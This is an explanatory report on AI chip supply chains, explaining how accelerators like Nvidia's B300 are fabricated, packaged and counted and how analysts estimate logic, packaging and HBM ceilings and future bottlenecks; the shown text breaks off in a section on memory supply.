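# Forecasting AI chip production in the United States, China and Taiwan, and what depends on it for security and finance

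## How is an AI chip made, and which companies and countries make it?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. American companies design most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates the circuits, largely in Taiwan, and two South Korean firms make most of the memory. China is building a separate supply chain because US export controls (rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad) bar it from buying many of the best chips and chipmaking machines. Governments want to forecast how many AI chips each supply chain will make because that number limits how much AI a country can train and run for military and commercial purposes. Investors want the same forecast because the chip industry's revenue and the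 return on data centres under construction depend on how many chips are made.

Nvidia's B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is used here as an example to show who does what. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, expects the B300 and its successor, Rubin, to make up most of what Nvidia sells in 2026. "Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon or the finished device. Here, a die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished device, with several dies and their memory joined together. A B300 package holds two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory.

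### From design to finished wafer

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the B300 and contracts suppliers to fabricate the wafers and to package, assemble and test the chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* calls this a "fabless" strategy. The B300's two logic dies have 208 billion transistors (microscopic switches) between them, according to Nvidia's technical description, and engineers need specialised software to lay out that many. Three firms sell about 74 per cent of that software. Design takes years, but a company does it only once per product, so it rarely affects a forecast of next year's output.

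Fabrication begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. TSMC builds up the transistors and their wiring on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical processes then etch or fill the exposed pattern. The older form of lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newer form uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. A factory without them can still print quite fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this is slower and more expensive.

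Manufacturers name each generation of the technology, or process node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, but the names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part. Nvidia uses TSMC's 4NP process for the B300. Despite its name, 4NP belongs to the 5 nm generation, and TSMC says its 4 nm variants follow design rules compatible with 5 nm. Nvidia's Rubin moves to 3 nm.

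Foundries, or contract chip factories, do not usually publish how long a product spends on the production line, but the common rule of thumb for an advanced node is three to four months from bare wafer to finished wafer.

### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−D × A), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. With one defect per 10 cm² of wafer (D = 0.1), 67 per cent of 4 cm² dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of 8 cm² dies.

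The wafer has about 70 defects whatever the size of the dies, but each defect spoils less silicon when the dies are small. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 143 dies of 4 cm² or 64 dies of 8 cm². At these yields, about 96 of the small dies or 29 of the large ones would work, so the small dies give about 65 per cent more working silicon by area.

Real yields are higher than this simple formula predicts, partly because designers include spare circuits and can sell a die with a faulty block switched off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on what goes into each accelerator, uses yields of 50 to 85 per cent for logic dies at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield,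 since it now depends more on SMIC, a Chinese foundry whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

Designers still make large dies because signals travel faster and use less power within a die than between dies. Those who want speed make dies close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 850 mm². Both logic dies in Nvidia's B300 are near that limit. To get more area than one die allows, Nvidia had to put two side by side and join them with a very fast link.

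### Memory, packaging and servers

A logic die sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) is too far away, across a circuit board, and has too few connections to keep it supplied. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking DRAM dies and placing the stack beside the logic die, with thousands of short wires between them. The B300 has 288 GB of a generation called HBM3E, in eight 36 GB stacks of twelve 3 GB layers each. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, had 80 GB.

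Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected SK Hynix to keep the dominant share of HBM supply in 2026.

HBM is hard to make. Vertical connections run through every layer of the stack and take up room that could have held data. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compares two SK Hynix products and finds that the conventional one stores 85 per cent more per square millimetre. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports TrendForce figures showing that HBM yields were 20 to 30 per cent below those of DDR5, the standard memory of the time. Production took more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5. The TrendForce figures date from the start of 2024 and cover an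 older generation of HBM, so they are only a guide to the scale of the delay for the B300. Low yields and long production times explain why buyers commit to memory early, often with orders they cannot cancel.

Packaging combines the logic dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The B300 uses a version of CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's method of mounting both on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that testing the logic wafer and sawing it into dies takes one to four weeks. The dies then spend about eight weeks in CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing. If the package fails, the logic dies and memory attached to it usually have to be scrapped too. Yields for the simpler form of CoWoS are 95 to 99 per cent. Epoch assumes somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists as the B300's packaging.

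Packaging also makes American fabrication dependent on Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona factory, but the company still relied on Taiwan to finish the chips, according to I-Connect007's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025).

Finally, contract manufacturers put the packages into servers. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. A common product is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 B300s and 36 general-purpose processors. Building and testing the rack adds some weeks, depending on the system and where the parts come from. Most of this work happens in Asia, though Nvidia is expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America.

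Because these steps take months, a near-term forecast is partly a count of chips already in production. Epoch allows about ten weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, between a finished logic wafer and a shipped accelerator. Fabricating the wafer takes three to four months before that, so a B300 that ships in mid-December was a bare wafer in June or early July. Production of its memory had probably begun by the spring.

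### How few suppliers there are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the inputs to AI and got 4,174 for HBM, which is what shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give (3,249 + 484 + 441).

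The table uses Akimitsu's figures for the 2025 market, except in the logic row. The share in that row is Epoch AI's central estimate of TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below, and the index is the square of that share.

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
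| Logic, 5 nm and below | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | about 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | 8,100 |

These scores depend on how each market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, so TSMC's share would be higher in a market for CoWoS alone and lower in one that included every kind of advanced packaging. The index also treats each step separately, although TSMC dominates two of them and a stoppage at TSMC would hit both at once. And it is calculated by company, so it does not reflect that two of the three HBM makers have their headquarters in the same country.

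For most of the AI chip supply chain, a loss of supply is a more serious danger than a rise in prices. Akimitsu points out that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Epoch estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic wafers. If TSMC had doubled its wafer prices, their component bill would have risen by about 13 per cent, which companies with Nvidia's margins could have absorbed. If TSMC had delivered no wafers, the four could have made almost no chips at any price. HBM is a partial exception because it accounted for $31.5 billion, or 60 per cent of the bill, so its price matters too.

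The leading firms in China's supply chain are Huawei, which designs the chips; SMIC, which fabricates the logic; and CXMT, which is starting to produce HBM. The chain is not yet fully separate from foreign suppliers. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI cites, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### Capacity, production and installed stock

Reports on AI chips often don't distinguish between capacity, production and installed stock, which can differ widely. Capacity is what factories could make if they ran at full load, production is what they finish, and installed stock is the number of chips already in use in data centres.

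Chipmaking capacity is usually measured in wafers per month. Packaging capacity is too, though those wafers carry interposers. A single monthly figure can mislead when factories are growing quickly. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry reports collected by Epoch AI. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives 840,000 wafers a year, but TSMC did not have that capacity for most of 2025. If capacity grew steadily between the two dates, the factories could have processed about 645,000 wafers during the year, so the year-end rate overstates the total by 30 per cent.

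Production usually falls short of capacity because yield is imperfect, so some units are defective, and because a package needs all its parts. A company with enough logic dies for 1.2 million packages but enough HBM for only 1 million can finish 1 million. HBM is then the binding constraint, meaning the input in shortest supply relative to need, and the company stores the extra dies.

Not every finished chip is put to use right away. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Epoch estimates that the rule stranded 600,000 to 700,000 of them. According to Reuters, Nvidia was also holding about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year, which Epoch believes it probably hoped to sell in China. All these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity and belong in a count of production, but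 they were not yet running AI models.

Nobody publishes a full count of installed AI chips. The closest substitute is a running total of sales, such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers the major designers. Sales totals somewhat overstate the installed stock because they include chips still waiting for a building or a power connection and chips that owners have since retired. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's rated computing speed divided by that of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as roughly half an H100e.

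The difference between stock and production matters most when production is disrupted. If world production had doubled every year for a long time and chips never wore out, the stock would equal about two years of output at the latest annual rate, and the next year's production would double it. If every factory stopped for that year, data centres would keep running on the chips they had, but the stock at the end of the year would be half its expected size.

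## How do analysts turn factory capacity into a number of chips?

An AI chip package needs working logic dies, space on a packaging wafer and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To estimate how many packages the industry could make, analysts calculate how many each input would allow if the other two were unlimited. The lowest of these three figures is the maximum output.

Epoch AI uses this arithmetic in its AI Chip Components dataset, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch starts with the chips those companies made and estimates the inputs they used:

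- logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

For a chip with two logic dies, "dies per wafer" means pairs of dies. Epoch measures HBM in dollars because public estimates of the whole HBM market are in dollars.

A forecaster who starts with factory capacity solves the same formulas for the number of chips:

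- logic ceiling = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield
- packaging ceiling = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- HBM ceiling = HBM supply in dollars × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte)

Packaging yield affects all three ceilings because a failed package usually wastes its dies and memory. A better packaging yield raises every ceiling by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is lowest. A better die yield raises only the logic ceiling, so it adds no chips while memory limits production. Analysts use a similar model for Huawei, with the wafers and memory that China can make or buy as the inputs.

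### Estimating the supply of each input

TSMC reports how many wafers it ships in total, but not how many come from each process node. It does report each node's share of its wafer revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.08 billion from the 5 nm family, which includes the process Nvidia uses for the B300. At $17,500 a wafer, that is 576,000 wafers. Epoch's price range of $16,000 to $19,000 gives about 530,000 to 630,000. Epoch then divides the 576,000 by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90 per cent, to get a world total of 640,000.

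Epoch estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in the quarter that ended in August 2025. If its share was 21 per cent, the whole market was worth about $9.5 billion. A share of 19 per cent would make it about $10.5 billion, so a small error in the share has a large effect on the estimate. For SK Hynix, Epoch first has to estimate HBM revenue from the company's DRAM revenue and its remarks about how much of that came from HBM. Epoch checks the quarterly results against Micron's estimates of the annual market, which were about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

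TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch takes industry analysts' year-end estimates and draws a straight line between them. Using the midpoints of the estimates for the end of 2024 and 2025, this method gives an average capacity of about 66,000 wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025, or 198,000 for the quarter. These figures don't come from company accounts, so they are probably the least certain of the three.

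### The three ceilings for a B300-type chip

Suppose that in the fourth quarter of 2025 manufacturers had put every available input into a chip like Nvidia's B300.

Each of its two logic dies has an area of about 800 mm². A wafer with an unusable 3 mm rim has room for about 62 of them, or 31 pairs. (The earlier figure of 64 ignored the rim.) For the B200, an earlier Nvidia chip with dies of about the same size, Epoch AI uses a central estimate of 60 per cent for die yield and a range of 65 to 95 per cent for packaging yield. This example uses the same 60 per cent die yield, and a packaging yield of 90 per cent because packaging yields improved during 2025. One logic wafer then provides enough dies for 31 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 16.7 good chips.

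Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer from the layout of the dies and memory stacks. Two large dies and eight 11 mm square memory stacks fit on an interposer of about 54 by 55 mm. A wafer has room for 16 interposers, which gives an average of 14.4 good chips at a 90 per cent yield. Epoch puts the cost of packaging at $17,000 per wafer, or about $1,180 per good chip. That is close to the $1,100 packaging cost for a B200 in Epoch's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

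Each chip has 288 GB of memory, which costs $4,320 at about $15 per gigabyte. Dividing by the packaging yield to account for failed packages raises the memory cost to $4,800 per good chip.

| Input | Supply, fourth quarter of 2025 | Good chips per unit of supply | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (TSMC 5 nm family) | 576,000 wafers | 16.7 per wafer | 9.6 million |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 198,000 wafers | 14.4 per wafer | 2.85 million |
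| HBM | $11.2 billion | 1 per $4,800 | 2.33 million |

HBM supply is the tightest constraint, limiting output to 2.33 million chips. Making that many would use 82 per cent of the packaging capacity and 24 per cent of the logic wafers. Actual use that quarter was similar. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used 97 per cent of the world's HBM and 84 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, though they made several kinds of chip.

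If memory makers had supplied 30 per cent more HBM, the HBM ceiling would have risen to 3.03 million, but packaging capacity would have limited output to 2.85 million, an increase of only 22 per cent. Any further increase would have required more packaging capacity, which would have had to more than triple to reach the logic ceiling.

That logic ceiling is unrealistically high, however, because it counts every wafer TSMC makes in the 5 nm family, and makers of phones, PCs and networking chips want those wafers too. If TSMC used a quarter of them for AI chips, the logic ceiling would be 2.4 million, and logic would become the binding constraint almost as soon as the memory shortage eased. Which constraint binds after memory therefore depends on how TSMC divides its wafers among customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a "softer constraint"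 in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for existing wafers. They could not get more HBM or CoWoS this way, because almost all of it already went to AI.

The result that memory binds first depends on the assumptions used. At $14 per gigabyte, the bottom of Epoch's price range, the HBM ceiling would be 2.5 million. The lowest industry estimates of CoWoS capacity would give a packaging ceiling of about 2.65 million, so memory would still bind. But if only 13 packages fitted on a wafer, the packaging ceiling would fall to 2.32 million and packaging would narrowly bind first.

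A single figure for packaging capacity can also hide a shortage. The B300 needs CoWoS-L, while many other AI chips use the simpler CoWoS-S. According to industry reports cited by Epoch, stocks of CoWoS-S were building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. A model that added the two together would have shown spare capacity that Nvidia could not use for its newest chips.

### Year-end rates and production lags

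Multiplying a year-end monthly rate by 12 overstates the output of a growing factory, as the CoWoS figures for 2025 showed. If packaging capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the start of a year to 130,000 at the end, it averages 100,000 a month, so the factories can process 1.2 million wafers during the year. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 1.56 million, which is 30 per cent too high. The extra 360,000 wafers would inflate an estimate of B300-type chips by about 5 million.

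The 1.2 million figure depends on capacity growing steadily through the year. If all the new capacity opened on 1 October, the factories could process only 1.02 million wafers, even though their rates at the start and end of the year would be the same as under steady growth.

Production lags reduce the number of chips shipped within the year. A chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, so chips shipped in January used packaging capacity from November and December. If capacity had also been growing by 5,000 wafers a month in the previous year, the chips shipped in the calendar year would have used about 1.09 million wafers.

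Epoch AI applies these lags quarter by quarter. The lag for logic is ten weeks and a quarter has 13, so Epoch assigns 77 per cent of the logic wafers to the quarter before the sale. For packaging and HBM, with a lag of eight weeks, it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter. Epoch counts a logic wafer when TSMC completes it, because TSMC's revenue figures cover completed wafers. It counts packaging when the chip enters the packaging line, because the capacity figures measure how much the line can take in.

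The choice of lag affects the results. In an earlier version of its model, Epoch AI dated logic wafer production 16 weeks before chip shipment and estimated that the four designers used about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Its current estimate is about 10 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of world wafer supply. With a 16-week lag, the chips made in 2025 drew partly on wafers from 2024, when TSMC made fewer of them, so the estimated supply was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Epoch's quarterly figures for calendar 2025 add up to 3.8 million.

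### Counting chips from company accounts

Capacity sets an upper limit on production. Analysts use companies' financial accounts to estimate how many chips were actually made. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, which was $111 billion from February to October 2025, and uses the company's remarks to investors to divide it among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the B300 that price is $38,000 to $49,000, so $10 billion of B300 revenue could represent 204,000 to 263,000 chips.

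Analysts have had one good chance to check this method against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. For the previous generation, Hopper, it gave 4.3 million against Huang's 4 million. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or it may have assumed Blackwell prices that were too high.

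Google's TPUs require more guesswork because Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that reports only its total AI revenue. Broadcom told investors to expect $10.7 billion of AI revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40 per cent for networking products and assumed that 85 per cent of the rest came from Google, which left $5.46 billion. It then adjusted for Broadcom's fiscal calendar and divided by estimated prices to get an estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter, with a 90 per cent interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

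Sales figures miss chips a company has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch attributes 70 to 80 per cent of it to AI chips. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch divides that value by an estimated production cost per chip instead of a selling price. Unfinished chips are harder to count because some have used only logic wafers, while others already contain memory. Epoch assumes 70 per cent of them have reached packaging, because packaging and final testing take most of the time between a finished wafer and a finished chip.

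The April 2025 export rule left Nvidia with H20 chips it could not sell, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of this stock. Dividing that amount by Epoch's estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports give the same range, which provides some support for the cost estimates.

### Uncertainty in the estimates

Almost every number in these formulas is an estimate, so Epoch AI uses a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input from a plausible range. It then reports the median result and an interval that contains 90 per cent of the results.

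Epoch AI draws the B200's die yield from a triangular distribution that runs from 40 to 70 per cent, with values near 60 most likely. Half the draws fall below about 57 per cent, because the range extends further below 60 than above it.

Simulation is especially useful when the answer is the smallest of several uncertain numbers. Suppose the packaging and HBM ceilings are independent, and each is equally likely to be 2 million or 3 million chips. Each ceiling averages 2.5 million, but output reaches 3 million only if both are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Average output is therefore 2.25 million, not the 2.5 million a forecaster would predict by comparing the two averages. To avoid this error, a simulation should find the lowest ceiling in each run and then average the results.

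The runs can still give too narrow a range if the inputs are related. Epoch AI's earlier version drew each input independently, so a low value for one often offset a high value for another. But a new product may have poor die yield and poor packaging yield at the same time. If three inputs are multiplied together and each could be 10 per cent too high, the combined error would typically be about 17 per cent if the errors were independent, but 33 per cent if they moved together.

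In a meaningful share of runs, the four designers use more CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 than TSMC had. The likely cause is timing, since a small error in the lag can move a lot of production into the wrong quarter. Over the whole of 2025, the probability that estimated use exceeds supply is about zero for CoWoS and 5 per cent for HBM, so Epoch trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

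### Checks against other estimates

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has published estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer shipments. Epoch AI compared them with its own figures for 2025, which it calculated by dividing revenue by a fixed price of $20,000 a wafer. The last column shows the average price per wafer at which TSMC's revenue would match SemiAnalysis' count.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch (wafers) | SemiAnalysis (wafers) | Epoch higher by | Price implied by SemiAnalysis' count |
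|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

The two estimates differ by 4 to 13 per cent, which is small given that TSMC keeps the number private. But Epoch's figure is higher in every quarter, which suggests that an average price of $20,000 is somewhat too low. SemiAnalysis' counts for the year imply an average price of about $21,600, still within Epoch's range of $17,000 to $22,000. Epoch suggests that the average price varied during the year as TSMC's mix of products and customers changed.

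Epoch's packaging estimates are also close to most others. It calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. Epoch estimates 81,000 wafers for Google in 2025, and Global Semi Research estimates 80,000. JP Morgan's figure is 96,000, but it covers everything Broadcom ordered and may include chips for other customers. These checks are not all independent. For instance, the trade site SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures Epoch starts from and some of the market shares it checks its results against.

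In the last quarter of 2024, 36 per cent of the estimated world supply of HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to any of the four American designers in the model. Shipments to China seem to explain much of this gap, which might otherwise suggest an error in the model. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December alone, just before US export controls on HBM took effect. Epoch values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the unexplained amount.

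Forecasts that measure HBM in dollars have to account for changes in its price. If the price rises by 20 per cent and the supply in gigabytes stays the same, the HBM market grows by 20 per cent without allowing any more chips to be made. A forecaster who updates the size of the market but keeps last year's price will predict too many chips.

The model also leaves out the servers, networking equipment and electricity that finished chips need, so it can overstate how much computing power will come into use. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still listed data only up to the end of 2025, so any estimate for 2026 has to combine the formulas with newer figures for capacity, yields and prices.

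### What H100-equivalents measure

Analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e) to compare chips by rated computing speed. Epoch AI measures that speed in 8-bit operations per second, because AI companies now widely use 8-bit arithmetic to run models, and the major laboratories also train with it.

By this measure, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e in Epoch AI's sales data, AMD's MI300X as 1.3, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67 and the H20 as 0.15. The 2.33 million B300-type chips in the example above would come to about 5.9 million H100e. The choice of unit can change the apparent growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The computing power of those shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because Google was moving to more powerful models.

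H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but other parts of the system often limit how fast a chip can run an AI model. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) also accounts for memory speed, the speed of the network between chips and communication delays. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) adds memory capacity and the time chips spend waiting for one another.

Memory speed matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for its successor, the H200. The H100 could therefore read a 70 GB model about 48 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, so the H200 could generate text for a single user up to 43 per cent faster. IFP, an American think tank,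 points out that the two chips contain the same logic die and differ in their memory, so both count as 1 H100e. The H200's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each of them.

Comparing chips by their 8-bit performance also misses some differences between them. SemiAnalysis expected the B300 to perform 50 per cent more operations per second than the B200, but Epoch rates both chips at about 2.5 H100e because the B300's advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic.

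Software can keep a chip well below its rated speed. Judging by its specifications, AMD's MI300X should have beaten the H100 and H200, but Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested it for five months and found that those specifications were a poor guide to its real performance. AMD may have narrowed the gap since then, but the MI300X's H100e figure would stay the same, since better software does not change a chip's specifications.

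Epoch has begun to measure some of what H100e leaves out. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for running AI models that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li combined the index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

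H100e is also a poor guide to how much factory capacity a chip uses. Nvidia's write-off implies that an H20 cost about $2,700 to $3,200 to make, while Epoch estimates $3,480 for an H200. The H20's components therefore cost roughly 80 to 90 per cent as much as the H200's, but the chip provides only 15 per cent of the H100e. So a forecaster needs to calculate the three ceilings for each type of chip and convert to H100e only at the end.

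## What limits world production of AI chips, and how fast can it grow?

In late 2026, memory and 3 nm logic wafers were the scarcest inputs to AI chips. Packaging was the scarcest two years earlier, and the machines that print the circuits may be the scarcest by the end of the decade. The supply of each input takes a different amount of time to expand, so a forecast for a given year depends on which one is scarce that year.

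### From packaging to memory

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. More than a third of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still went elsewhere in the last quarter of 2024, so extra memory would not have let the four companies make many more chips. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and by the end of the year the four companies were using about 84 per cent of it.

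High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. US export controls closed the Chinese market to HBM makers, which freed some supply, but demand from American chip designers grew faster. Nvidia's B300, for example, uses about twice as much HBM as the older H200. The four designers bought about 90 per cent of the HBM sold in 2025, and nearly all of what was sold in the second half of the year.

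*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a summary of a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, dates these shortages differently. It puts the packaging shortage in 2023, followed by data centres and electricity in 2024 and 2025, logic wafers and memory from 2026, and lithography machines from 2028 to 2030. The accounts differ partly because Patel includes what buyers need to run their chips, while Epoch counts only the components inside them.

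### Why packaging expands fastest

Packaging lines use less demanding equipment than wafer factories, and TSMC has alternatives when its own lines are full. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC has sent CoWoS work to outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, and that Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, a competing method from Intel. The main delay is the wait for tools, which is seven to nine months or more according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

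The figure of 200,000 wafers a month in Chen's title is a market rumour, and the yearly total it implies depends on whether it is a year-end rate or a yearly average. If TSMC starts 2027 at 130,000 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, and rises steadily to 200,000 by the end of the year, it can process about 1.98 million wafers in 2027. If 200,000 is the average, it can process 2.4 million. At 14.4 good chips per wafer, the difference is about 6 million B300-type chips.

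Even at the lower figure, there would be enough capacity to package 28 million such chips, which would need about 9 billion gigabytes of HBM. That is roughly twice the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026. Unless HBM supply doubles in a year, HBM should still run out before packaging capacity does.

Reports conflict on how tight packaging capacity is in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply. Both could be right, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have. It has no reason to build packaging lines that would stand idle, so its CoWoS packaging lines can stay nearly full without limiting production.

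### Outbidding phone makers for 3 nm wafers

AI chip companies could easily outbid other customers for advanced logic wafers when AI chips used only about a tenth of the supply. But in 2026 most of the main AI chip families were moving to TSMC's 3 nm node, which phone makers also use.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027. Their figures include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. If total 3 nm output stayed flat, AI would get about 43 per cent more wafers (86 ÷ 60). If TSMC raised total output by 20 per cent, AI would get 72 per cent more.

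That kind of growth can't be repeated. Once AI has 86 per cent of 3 nm wafers, taking the rest from phone and PC makers would increase its supply by only 16 per cent. If total output also rose by another 20 per cent, AI's supply could grow by at most 40 per cent in 2028. After 2027, growth in AI logic depends mostly on new factories and on the next node, 2 nm.

Reallocating wafers from phones would also yield fewer AI chips than one might expect. Chiam and colleagues calculate that using a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers planned for 2026 for AI instead would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Reallocating 5 per cent would produce about 100,000 more Rubins.

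TSMC can't quickly add 3 nm lines because it has run out of clean room, the dust-free factory space where the machines stand. It has to finish new buildings before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to last two years from March 2026. They blame late investment, noting that the AI boom began in late 2022 but TSMC's annual capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

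TSMC has since changed its plans. It does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but it is now preparing four more 3 nm factories, according to the Chinese transcript of its October 2026 earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*). The first should start volume production in the first half of 2027, the second in the third quarter of that year and the other two in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, and it expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

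A chip takes about six months to go from bare wafer to shipment, so most of the extra output from these factories will come in 2028 or later. In 2027, the additional wafers will have to come mainly from converted equipment, higher productivity and capacity taken from other customers.

### Why memory is slow to catch up

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and that the ratio will approach four with HBM4, which reached the market in 2026. Each gigabyte of HBM that memory makers add in an existing factory therefore displaces three or four gigabytes of standard DRAM.

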